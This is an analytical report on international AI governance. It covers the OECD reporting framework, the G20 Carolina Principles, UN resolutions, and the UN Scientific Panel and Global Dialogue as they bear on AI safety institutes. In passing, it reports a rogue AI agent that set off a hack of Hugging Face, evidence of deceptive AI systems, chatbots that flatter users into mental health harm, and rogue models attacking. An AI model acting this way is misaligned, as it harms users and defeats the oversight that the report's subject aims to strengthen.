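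The companies also wrote for different readers. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the employees who had written the answers. Some wanted to show international bodies that their company followed emerging norms, while others were writing for regulators, business customers or the general public. Several found the questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Some had mainly reorganised already public information. Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese and the other four were large American firms, so the interviews provide little evidence about small companies elsewhere.

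Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports then available, received 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused more on specific models. A customer comparing two suppliers could therefore find a general policy in one report and details about a single product in the other.

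Their more serious criticism is that companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and that most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions effectively asked only whether an organisation did something. Some of the large model developers, which had the most to report, mainly linked to documents on their own websites. They can change those documents later, which makes it hard to compare reports from year to year.

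The study has weaknesses too. The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels, so the answers do not represent the field. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. Despite these ties, which could have softened its criticism, the study found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify".

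*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that companies will name the main dangers of their technology. The study examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This suggests that companies left to choose will write about the more familiar risks. However, the result is about corporate disclosure in general. The documents were mostly annual reports and policies, and the sample leaves out several leading developers because they had no listed shares. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one.

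### The case for a voluntary scheme

The OECD mainly argues that common reporting builds trust and spreads good practice. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, said that voluntary reporting could also reduce the differences between national rules and help smaller firms adopt AI (OECD, 2025). This argument is as much about markets as about safety, so on this view a scheme that helped thousands of firms buy AI with more confidence would be a success even if it never uncovered a dangerous model.

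Writing the reports also has modest benefits inside the companies, whether or not outsiders read them. Several participants told the OECD that the process had clarified who was responsible for what and had made technical, legal and executive staff talk to one another.

The scheme may also save companies work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of the French centre CeSIA, compared the revised questionnaire with the European Union's AI law and its code of practice for general-purpose models. It found that 80% of the questions touched on European requirements, and that 58% of those questions matched the requirements strongly or partly. A company can therefore reuse evidence it has prepared for the European regulator. The public can read the resulting report, while much of what goes to the regulator stays private.

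The best precedent comes from climate policy. As Saeri and colleagues recount, companies reported their emissions inconsistently until an international task force recommended a common format in 2017. Regulators later built on that format in binding standards. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions, their emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of European peers. This history supports the OECD's view that a voluntary scheme can help prepare for binding rules, but the 8% cut followed a legal requirement, which the Reporting Framework lacks.

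People still disagree about whether the reports should be ranked. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly. Their worry was reasonable, because a company that admits its failures could rank below one that hides them. But Bogen and colleagues point out that without some comparison, a company with excellent practices gains little from describing them. Rankings would be less risky if someone independent checked the companies' answers first.

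### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD responded to several of these complaints in version 2.0, which it launched in Paris on 28 May after a pilot in seven countries (OECD, 2026). The new version combines tick-boxes with written explanations. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, build applications on them or only use them, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions. It also covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The changes should make reports easier to write and compare, but the OECD still does not verify them.

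More than 50 organisations pledged to report. On 2 October the OECD published 31 reports, including new ones from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four more followed in November. By then, fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged were on the list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those not listed. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not published an update.

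Diplomacy appears to affect who takes part. No French organisation reported in 2025, but in 2026, under France's G7 presidency, nine of the 31 reports came from France, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in 2025 and seven of the 31 in 2026, and its ministry has written a question-by-question guide for companies. No organisation from Britain, home of the first safety institution, reported in either year.

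The full analysis of the new reports has not appeared. The OECD originally set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for reports it would include. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, gave a new deadline of 15 January 2027.

A second early look, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 described how they included agents in risk management over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This matters because a harmless model can do damage if someone connects it to a company's payment system.

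The first version of the form would probably not have produced such figures, because companies could interpret its open questions in many ways. The later version has a direct question about agents, so it is informative that six of the 26 companies report no specific way of identifying the risks agents pose. The 20 positive answers are weaker evidence, since a company can tick the box whether its process is thorough or superficial.

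### Do safety institutions use the reports?

There is no public record of a safety institution using the company reports to choose a model, design a test or write guidance. The closest known contact was a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, where members of Japan's AI Safety Institute joined officials, academics and most of the interviewed companies to discuss the scheme. The institute's attendance shows interest, but Ema and colleagues do not describe it using the reports afterwards.

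The American institute's work also seems to have supplied some material for the reports. Several of the first organizations to report mentioned working with the AI Safety Consortium, apparently the group of companies and researchers that the institute had brought together.

Safety institutions understandably make limited use of the reports, which contain few test results and no confidential information. Testers need access to a model and preferably the developer's own test results. The reports could still help an institution decide what to ask a developer or learn which safeguards the developer claims to have.

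A safety institute could also check the companies' reports, which the OECD does not do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI describes its risk management in a report under the OECD's Reporting Framework. If a test contradicted something in the report, the institute could tell the OECD, which could ask OpenAI for an explanation or remove the company from the list. This would require no new treaty or law, only that the institute be willing to share its finding and the OECD be willing to act on it.

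## What have the G20 countries agreed on AI?

The G20 accepted the OECD's AI principles as guidance in 2019, and its leaders included passages on AI in their declarations of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In September 2026 its ministers adopted the Carolina Principles for emerging technologies. The G20 has never given developers of advanced AI a list of safety measures like the G7's Code of Conduct. Because the G20 has no permanent staff, its emphasis on AI has changed with the host country.

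### New Delhi, Rio de Janeiro and Johannesburg

The G20 leaders met in India in September 2023, seven weeks before the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima texts. Their New Delhi declaration reaffirmed the 2019 principles and listed issues that governments had to address, including human rights, transparency, safety and human oversight. The leaders promised "a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would take account of the risks. This wording allowed members that wanted regulation and members that did not to sign the same text. They also agreed to discuss "international governance for AI" further and to promote AI that serves the UN's 2030 development goals. These last two commitments added little to the 2019 principles, which already covered international cooperation and sustainable development.

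Brazil shifted the G20's emphasis towards workers and poorer countries. In the Rio de Janeiro declaration of November 2024, the leaders acknowledged that AI could create opportunities for workers but also threaten their rights and well-being. They wanted developing countries to have a voice in governing AI and to get help building their own capacity. They also recognised the United Nations' role in AI cooperation "alongside other existing fora", which could include the OECD and the G7.

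Neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Rio declaration mentions a public body to test AI models. No such body existed when the leaders met in New Delhi. By the Rio summit, several governments had one, and these institutions founded their international network in the same month, but the leaders did not use the occasion to endorse this work.

The United States did not attend the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and declined to join its declaration. The other leaders wanted AI to be "human-centered" and "development-oriented", according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, an opinion piece by Konstantinos Komaitis. They called for trustworthy data governance, digital public infrastructure and help for countries on the margins of the digital economy, and they aligned themselves with UNESCO's work on AI ethics. Komaitis warmly praises these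 positions but mentions no commitment on testing models.

Komaitis also calls the result "genuinely new", which is too generous because the leaders had already linked AI to development in New Delhi and Rio. Komaitis predicted that norms would be hard to change once set, so the United States risked having to follow rules that others had written. Less than ten months later, the United States was chairing the G20, and ministers adopted an American proposal that kept little of the Johannesburg agenda.

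### The Carolina Principles

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the meeting, according to the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers adopted a set of principles, a longer statement and a list of objectives on AI skills. All three are non-binding.

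The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* do not mention artificial intelligence. The omission follows from their underlying argument that governments face much the same questions with every new technology and should learn from how they handled older ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the meeting that policymakers should not treat each emerging technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem", Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters.

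The 24 aims follow a technology through three stages:

| Stage | Aims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 7 | Fund basic research that attracts private money; simplify grant paperwork; share results from abandoned projects |
| Commercialisation | 8 | Relax some rules for supervised trials; speed up permits for pilot projects; use government purchasing to create early markets |
| Adoption | 9 | Apply existing rules for each sector; limit new rules to gaps; count the cost of delay |

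Most of the first list is general science policy. The second relies heavily on regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Ministers wanted these trials to keep "appropriate risk management" and governments to use the results when writing or revising regulations. They also reasoned that supervised trials carry lower risk and so should be considered for faster approval. That reasoning is sensible for a delivery drone tested in an empty field, but less so for advanced AI. Rozen and Whittington noted that a rogue OpenAI agent had recently set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which raised concern about how closely developers were watching their own tests.

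The third stage matters most for AI regulation. Governments should apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", because sector regulators know their field and already have enforcement powers. For example, if a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the banking regulator would handle it under banking law. Any new regulation should focus on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". The word "adequately" leaves governments room to write a new rule where existing law covers a problem on paper but works badly in practice.

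The ministers also said that governments should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve software that finds tumours earlier, some patients will miss out on treatment, and an official who counts only the harm from faulty software will overlook them. The ministers gave no method for weighing this cost. Weighing it is harder with a powerful new model, because governments can estimate the benefits of an early release fairly easily but not the chance of a disaster.

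Each list begins with the mild phrase "We aim to". A firmer sentence in the introduction calls on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, while leaving room for international discussions. The G20 leaders had gone further in 2023 than their ministers did in 2026, by agreeing to discuss international governance of AI. The emphasis on sovereignty fits what Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi in February, when he said the United States would "totally" reject global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

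### The statement and the skills objectives

The statement that the G20 (2026) issued with the principles does cover AI. It has six parts, on innovation policy, AI in public services, technical skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The ministers acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019, so the statement includes the earlier commitment on safety by reference. They did not mention the three leaders' declarations.

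The word "safety" does not appear in the Carolina Principles and appears only once in the statement, in a passage on using AI to compare test data between trading partners. Ministers preferred "secure" and "trustworthy". Before the meeting, Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). The principles do mention public trust, chiefly as a condition for wide adoption.

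On the same day, the G20 (2026) published the AI Prosperity Objectives, nine voluntary aims on training. They include apprenticeships, industry-funded doctoral places, age-appropriate AI lessons for pupils, and courses that may come with a promise of a job. Companies, universities and research bodies can support them through a separate AI Prosperity Compact. The ministers had factory and office work in mind, but the objectives could help a testing institution in the long run by producing more people who understand AI systems.

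### Did the ministers rule out new AI regulators?

Many news reports gave the impression that the G20 countries had agreed to avoid creating new AI regulators. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, described the principles as a call to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". TechRepublic made the same point in its headline, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

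Neither the Carolina Principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a clause. In its closest passages, the ministerial statement warns that outdated or inflexible regulation can hold back innovation and recommends using existing sector rules where appropriate. The skills objectives don't mention regulators.

Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development", as Rozen (2026) reported. This probably started the confusion over whether the principles reject new regulatory bodies. Kratsios described the principles to reporters on the first day but did not hand out a copy, so early reports had to rely on what American officials said. Journalists may also have seen an earlier draft, or treated the preference for existing sector rules as a rejection of new bodies.

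Kratsios's own description of the American proposal was also stricter than the wording the ministers adopted. On 1 September the proposal was to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to Outlook Business' *The US has urged G20 nations to avoid introducing new AI regulations*. The ministers agreed to "focus" it there, which allows a few new rules for familiar problems that "reserve" would have excluded.

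The principles do lean towards relying on existing regulators, as the news reports said. A government that regulates AI in banks under banking rules and AI in hospitals under medical rules has less need for a general AI regulator, and American officials plainly hoped others would draw that conclusion. But a government that wants a new regulator could also cite the principles to argue that advanced AI raises problems existing law does not cover, and that its choice of institutions is a matter of national sovereignty. Kratsios conceded part of this at the opening session when he said that members who adopted the principles would not have to harmonise their laws or standardise their regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*).

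The American government had not settled how to regulate AI at home either. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that officials were still debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, spoke against any new body when he addressed the G20 ministers. The White House had also finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release.

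Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all G20 nations, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles. The texts were issued on behalf of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which would exclude any member that did not attend. The United States had already left South Africa off its invitation list for the Miami summit, so Lutnick's "all" may well not include South Africa.

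### What this means for a body that only tests models

Even the clause that Washington wanted would have had little direct effect on most national AI safety institutions, because they are not regulators.

Several passages in the adopted texts could help a body that tests models. Ministers wanted governments to support testing infrastructure and the exchange of good practice between countries. In their statement's section on standards, they encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which fairly describes much of what testing institutes do and which an institute could quote to defend its budget.

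A safety institution should not rely too heavily on the line about testing in the Carolina Principles, because those tests are mostly meant to show whether a product works well enough to sell. A safety institution also wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the ministers by video to set up safety tests for AI systems, but they adopted no such commitment. The ministers also affirmed in their statement that consumers would decide through competition which AI models best met their needs. Consumers can hardly judge whether a model that writes good letters for them would also help a stranger attack a power station.

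Problems could arise if a government made tests compulsory before release, because the institution could then delay a product and developers could cite the passage on the downsides of delay. The European Union's AI Office, which is also a regulator, is closest to this position. But the EU's AI law predates the ministers' meeting, and the principles repeatedly defer to existing legal frameworks.

### The case for the American approach, and the objections

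The best argument for relying on existing regulators is that they know their subject. A medicines agency understands how a faulty diagnosis harms a patient, and a new AI agency would have to learn this. A new agency might also become outdated. The Next Web argued that governments would be designing it around a technology that nobody understands well, and that correcting it afterwards would be slow.

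Business groups welcomed the attention to the drawbacks of delay. C4IP (2026), an American group that campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, thanked Lutnick and Kratsios for recognising the "very real costs" of delaying or forgoing innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026) was also supportive, though it called for governments and companies to work together on "sensible regulatory frameworks". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. Huang also said companies should be responsible for making their products safe.

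These parties have a stake in the issue. Nearly all the largest AI companies are American, and Rozen and Whittington pointed out that Washington's aims largely matched what those companies wanted. This helps explain why a country with many leading developers would make the argument more readily than a country with none, though it does not make the argument wrong.

A more basic problem with Huang's rule is that it relies on regulators learning from small harms, as they have with cars, so it works badly where the first serious case could be a disaster. Much of the testing by safety institutions is meant to find dangerous abilities before anyone has used them.

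General-purpose models are also hard to regulate sector by sector. A bank's chatbot belongs to banking and a hospital's to medicine, but a newly trained model that can already break into computer networks does not yet belong to any sector. TechRepublic similarly complained that the agreement shifts the burden to agencies poorly equipped to deal with autonomous systems. The principles do allow new rules where existing ones leave a gap, so the dispute is partly about how large that gap is. The history of mature technologies offers little guidance on models that copy themselves or train other models, though people who see advanced AI as one more technology will think the gap is small.

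Some risks also cross borders, which makes it harder to defend the emphasis on sovereignty and on members making their own policies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, signed up to the agreement but told Bloomberg afterwards that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, as The Next Web noted.

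Europe and the United States may differ less in practice than the speeches suggested. Virkkunen also told reporters that they often ended up addressing the same safety concerns, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). The unpublished White House framework for reviewing models supports this view.

### The leaders' meeting in Miami

So far, only ministers have agreed to the principles. G20 leaders are due to consider them in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and The Star reported that formal adoption was expected there. Endorsement would give the principles more political weight but no legal force. It would also make the mistaken reading more damaging, because a minister who opposed a new AI regulator could then wrongly claim that the country's own leader had promised not to create one.

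AI is prominent on the programme. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume of essays for the meeting, lists three themes: growth, energy, and "super intelligence and digital innovation". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. How much the leaders will negotiate is less clear. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources in July who described an American agenda so thin that the summit would serve mainly as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется* (Волков, 2026) reported on 4 December that Russia is sending its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, to lead its delegation.

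### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the presidency next year and wants to bring safety back. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee the outline of a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

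- people can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

The second and third are close to what the G7 asked of developers in 2023 and have no counterpart in the Carolina Principles. If the whole G20 accepted them, China and India would be endorsing outside checks on the developers of the most advanced models for the first time in a G20 text.

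The plan also gives a national safety institution an unusual role in writing an international agreement. The AI Security Institute briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a letter it then published, and it is due to propose new international standards before the Miami meeting. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments. Here the institution came first and the principles may follow, but one would expect the reverse if such principles produced the institutions.

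Burnham is aiming for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027 but has accepted that governments may need to act sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He also indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI law, which has no timetable. For now, the government relies on existing specialist regulators, much as the Carolina Principles recommend. This slightly weakens Britain's negotiating position, because it will be asking other countries to accept independent checks on developers that British law does not require.

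Agreement will be hard to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 decides by consensus, so either country could block the compact. Britain could then go ahead with a smaller group of willing countries, but most of the world's leading models come from the United States and China, which might stay out.

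## What has the United Nations adopted?

The United Nations General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by China and one by the United States. It has also adopted the Global Digital Compact, which has a chapter on AI, and a resolution that set up a scientific panel and an annual conference. All four texts are non-binding.

| Text | Date | Who led it | How the Assembly adopted it |
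|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 21 March 2024 | United States | Without a vote |
| Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | 1 July 2024 | China | Without a vote |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | No single country | At a summit, as an annex to the Pact for the Future |
| Resolution 79/325, on the Panel and the Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations | Without a vote |

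The texts cover only civil AI. The three AI resolutions explicitly exclude military uses, and a June 2025 draft of the General Assembly's resolution on the Panel also places the Compact's commitments in the "non-military domain". Software that picks targets for an army is therefore outside their scope. The texts apply to a commercial chatbot, even one that could help a terrorist make a toxin, because it is a civil product.

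### The American resolution on safe AI

The draft resolution of 11 March 2024 listed 55 sponsors. By the time the Assembly adopted it, more than 120 countries besides the United States were backing it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The 55 early sponsors included all nine countries in the international network of safety institutions. Most of the other 46 have no such institution.

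The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) addresses testing mainly in one item of a list of seventeen. That item encourages states to support ways of finding, evaluating, testing and reducing risks during a system's development and before its deployment. These methods should "promote innovation" and be interoperable, so that one country can interpret another's results. The next item covers the period after release, when users and outsiders should be able to report weaknesses, misuse and incidents. Other items concern risk management, security and the exchange of information about advanced AI.

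States need only do these things "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities. The Assembly was firmer on human rights, calling on states to avoid or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that put those rights at undue risk.

"Safe" also has a broad meaning in the resolution. The Assembly defined safe, secure and trustworthy systems by a long list of qualities, including being explainable, inclusive, privacy-preserving and oriented towards sustainable development. The dangers it listed mostly concern discrimination, privacy, unequal access and setbacks to development, with accidents and malicious actors at the end. The list does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although the American representative spoke of "existential challenges" when introducing the text, according to the United Nations. A government could therefore follow the resolution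 by testing its welfare software for bias, without examining any frontier models.

### The Chinese resolution on capacity-building

China's resolution attracted more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to the UN record. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called the American resolution "more general" and thanked the United States for its help. In the same remarks, Fu criticised a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

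The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) aims mainly to help developing countries catch up. It encourages richer states to share knowledge, train people, transfer technology on agreed terms and set up joint laboratories. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that China could quote against American restrictions. China did not have to win a new concession to get this wording, because the American resolution contains nearly the same words.

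The text contains little on risk. Under it, states should weigh the benefits and dangers of using open-source AI more widely, and should act against racism and other forms of algorithmic bias. It mentions evaluation and testing only as stages in the life of an AI system, and does not require states to carry them out or arrange for others to do so.

### The Compact, the Panel and the Dialogue

The last of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* concerns AI. In the Compact, governments promised to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight, taking into account UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation among other texts. They called on standards organisations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety, and asked the Secretary-General to find voluntary ways of paying for capacity-building, but did not commit to testing AI models.

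The two most concrete commitments were to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both ideas came from an advisory body to the Secretary-General, which had in mind the existing scientific bodies on climate change and atomic radiation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Agreeing on the details then took eleven months.

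The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the United Nations. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

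The appointment procedure looks like a compromise. CSIS found that many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to have more say. The Secretary-General's shortlist helps with the first aim, and the General Assembly's power to appoint helps with the second.

The Panel publishes one report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects, and its co-chairs answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year. It reviews existing research and doesn't test models itself, so it has to rely on developers, universities and bodies such as the national safety institutions for evidence on what the newest models can do.

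The Assembly required the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which ruled out instructions to governments from the start. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that the co-chairs also defended this limit, arguing that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. This is a good reason, because a government that dislikes a proposed remedy has a motive to attack the science behind it. The drawback is that a minister deciding whether to fund a testing body will find reasons to worry in the report, but no advice on what to build.

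The Dialogue is an annual conference of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, held alternately in Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs write a summary, but governments don't negotiate a text. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are also to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The Assembly will then consider whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

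The United Nations gave the Dialogue no new funds from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on existing staff and voluntary contributions (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Their paper for a research centre at New York University, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed that governments use the Dialogue to prepare a negotiated roadmap, including a common framework for testing frontier models. This would go well beyond the Dialogue's present mandate.

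### No request for a safety institution

Governments did not ask one another in any of these texts to set up a body that tests AI. The American resolution comes closest, because someone would have to do the pre-deployment testing it describes, but the Assembly did not specify who. A company could test its own system without outside review.

The Chinese resolution comes closest in form because it encourages "capacity-building centres", but these would mainly teach skills and share experience. A country could include AI testing in their courses.

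The Compact says the Panel should draw on existing national initiatives and research networks. Safety institutions fit that description, so the Panel gives them an audience for their findings, but it doesn't require countries without an institution to open one. Resolution 79/325 adds only that the Dialogue's topics should include how to develop safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

Britain and Japan had already opened their institutes when the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution in March 2024. The network of national safety institutions had existed for nine months when the Assembly set up the Panel.

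### The Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI capabilities. The Panel also said that policymakers need scientific evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

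Tanner and colleagues report that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lagged behind. The United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The Panel documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users. It also found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release, the problem safety institutions exist to work on.

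Bengio was blunter than the report's summary. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports Bengio as saying that, with growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, science could not guarantee that more capable ones would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa was more concerned with who drives the technology, and said the forces pushing AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

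A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors criticized it in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The title of their critique, which Tanner and colleagues cite, includes the charge that the report "does not establish its independence".

The Panel's rules offer only partial reassurance about company influence. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so. However, the Assembly did not require the United Nations to publish these disclosures, nor did it bar people who work for AI companies from serving. It also encouraged private companies to support the Panel and the Dialogue with voluntary contributions, provided that these are public. This does not prove that a company has influenced the findings, but readers cannot rule it out without seeing the disclosures.

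### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, put attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The higher attendance figure may include people who registered but did not come. On either count, about 30 or fewer of the UN's 193 members were absent, a very good turnout for a new conference.

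The programme had four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its wider effects on society
- the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first.

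This result is understandable because most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so safety rules for developers would give their officials little to do at home. Many also lack the means to check foreign models. Camelli and de Mooij noted that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, and that many states have no infrastructure for safety testing. Such a government needs trained staff and access to computers before it can test anything. A safety institution would be a form of capacity, so the two priorities conflict less than the ranking suggests. But they compete for money, and a small country will probably spend its first funds on connectivity, skills and computers.

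Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention them either. Access to the technology was the one theme that recurred across these groups, and EJIL: Talk! described it as the most likely basis for real commitments.

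According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs similarly saw convergence on four points, which did not include testing frontier models. The points were AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in skills and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for countries to cooperate.

Experts at a Brookings event later in July were fairly positive about the meeting. Several valued it as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, but others found the debate abstract. The experts broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. The institutes had thus become a reference point in discussions of the UN process, though the UN's own texts do not mention them.

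### The American objection, and the replies

The United States led the first AI resolution under President Biden but changed course under President Trump. It did not force a vote on the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, but a month later White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day.

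CSIS gives three reasons for this position. The administration thinks international bodies favour burdensome rules, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values and are open to growing Chinese influence. It would rather set standards by selling American technology around the world. It was also sceptical about the most extreme dangers. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" eighteen months after an American diplomat had used similar language to introduce the 2024 resolution.

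The objection about central control does not describe the existing UN bodies very well, because the Panel cannot prescribe and the Dialogue cannot make rules. It makes more sense as a worry about what they could become. Kratsios expressed that worry in September 2026, when he told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump told the General Assembly the same month that America would not accept a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. Despite its objection, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

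China has replied most directly. At the Security Council in 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu criticised "unilateralism and protectionism" and argued for norms that all countries agree on. China also warned against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. CSIS sees self-interest in this position as well, because consensus rules would dilute American influence and American export controls are one of China's main complaints. China is also working outside the United Nations, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

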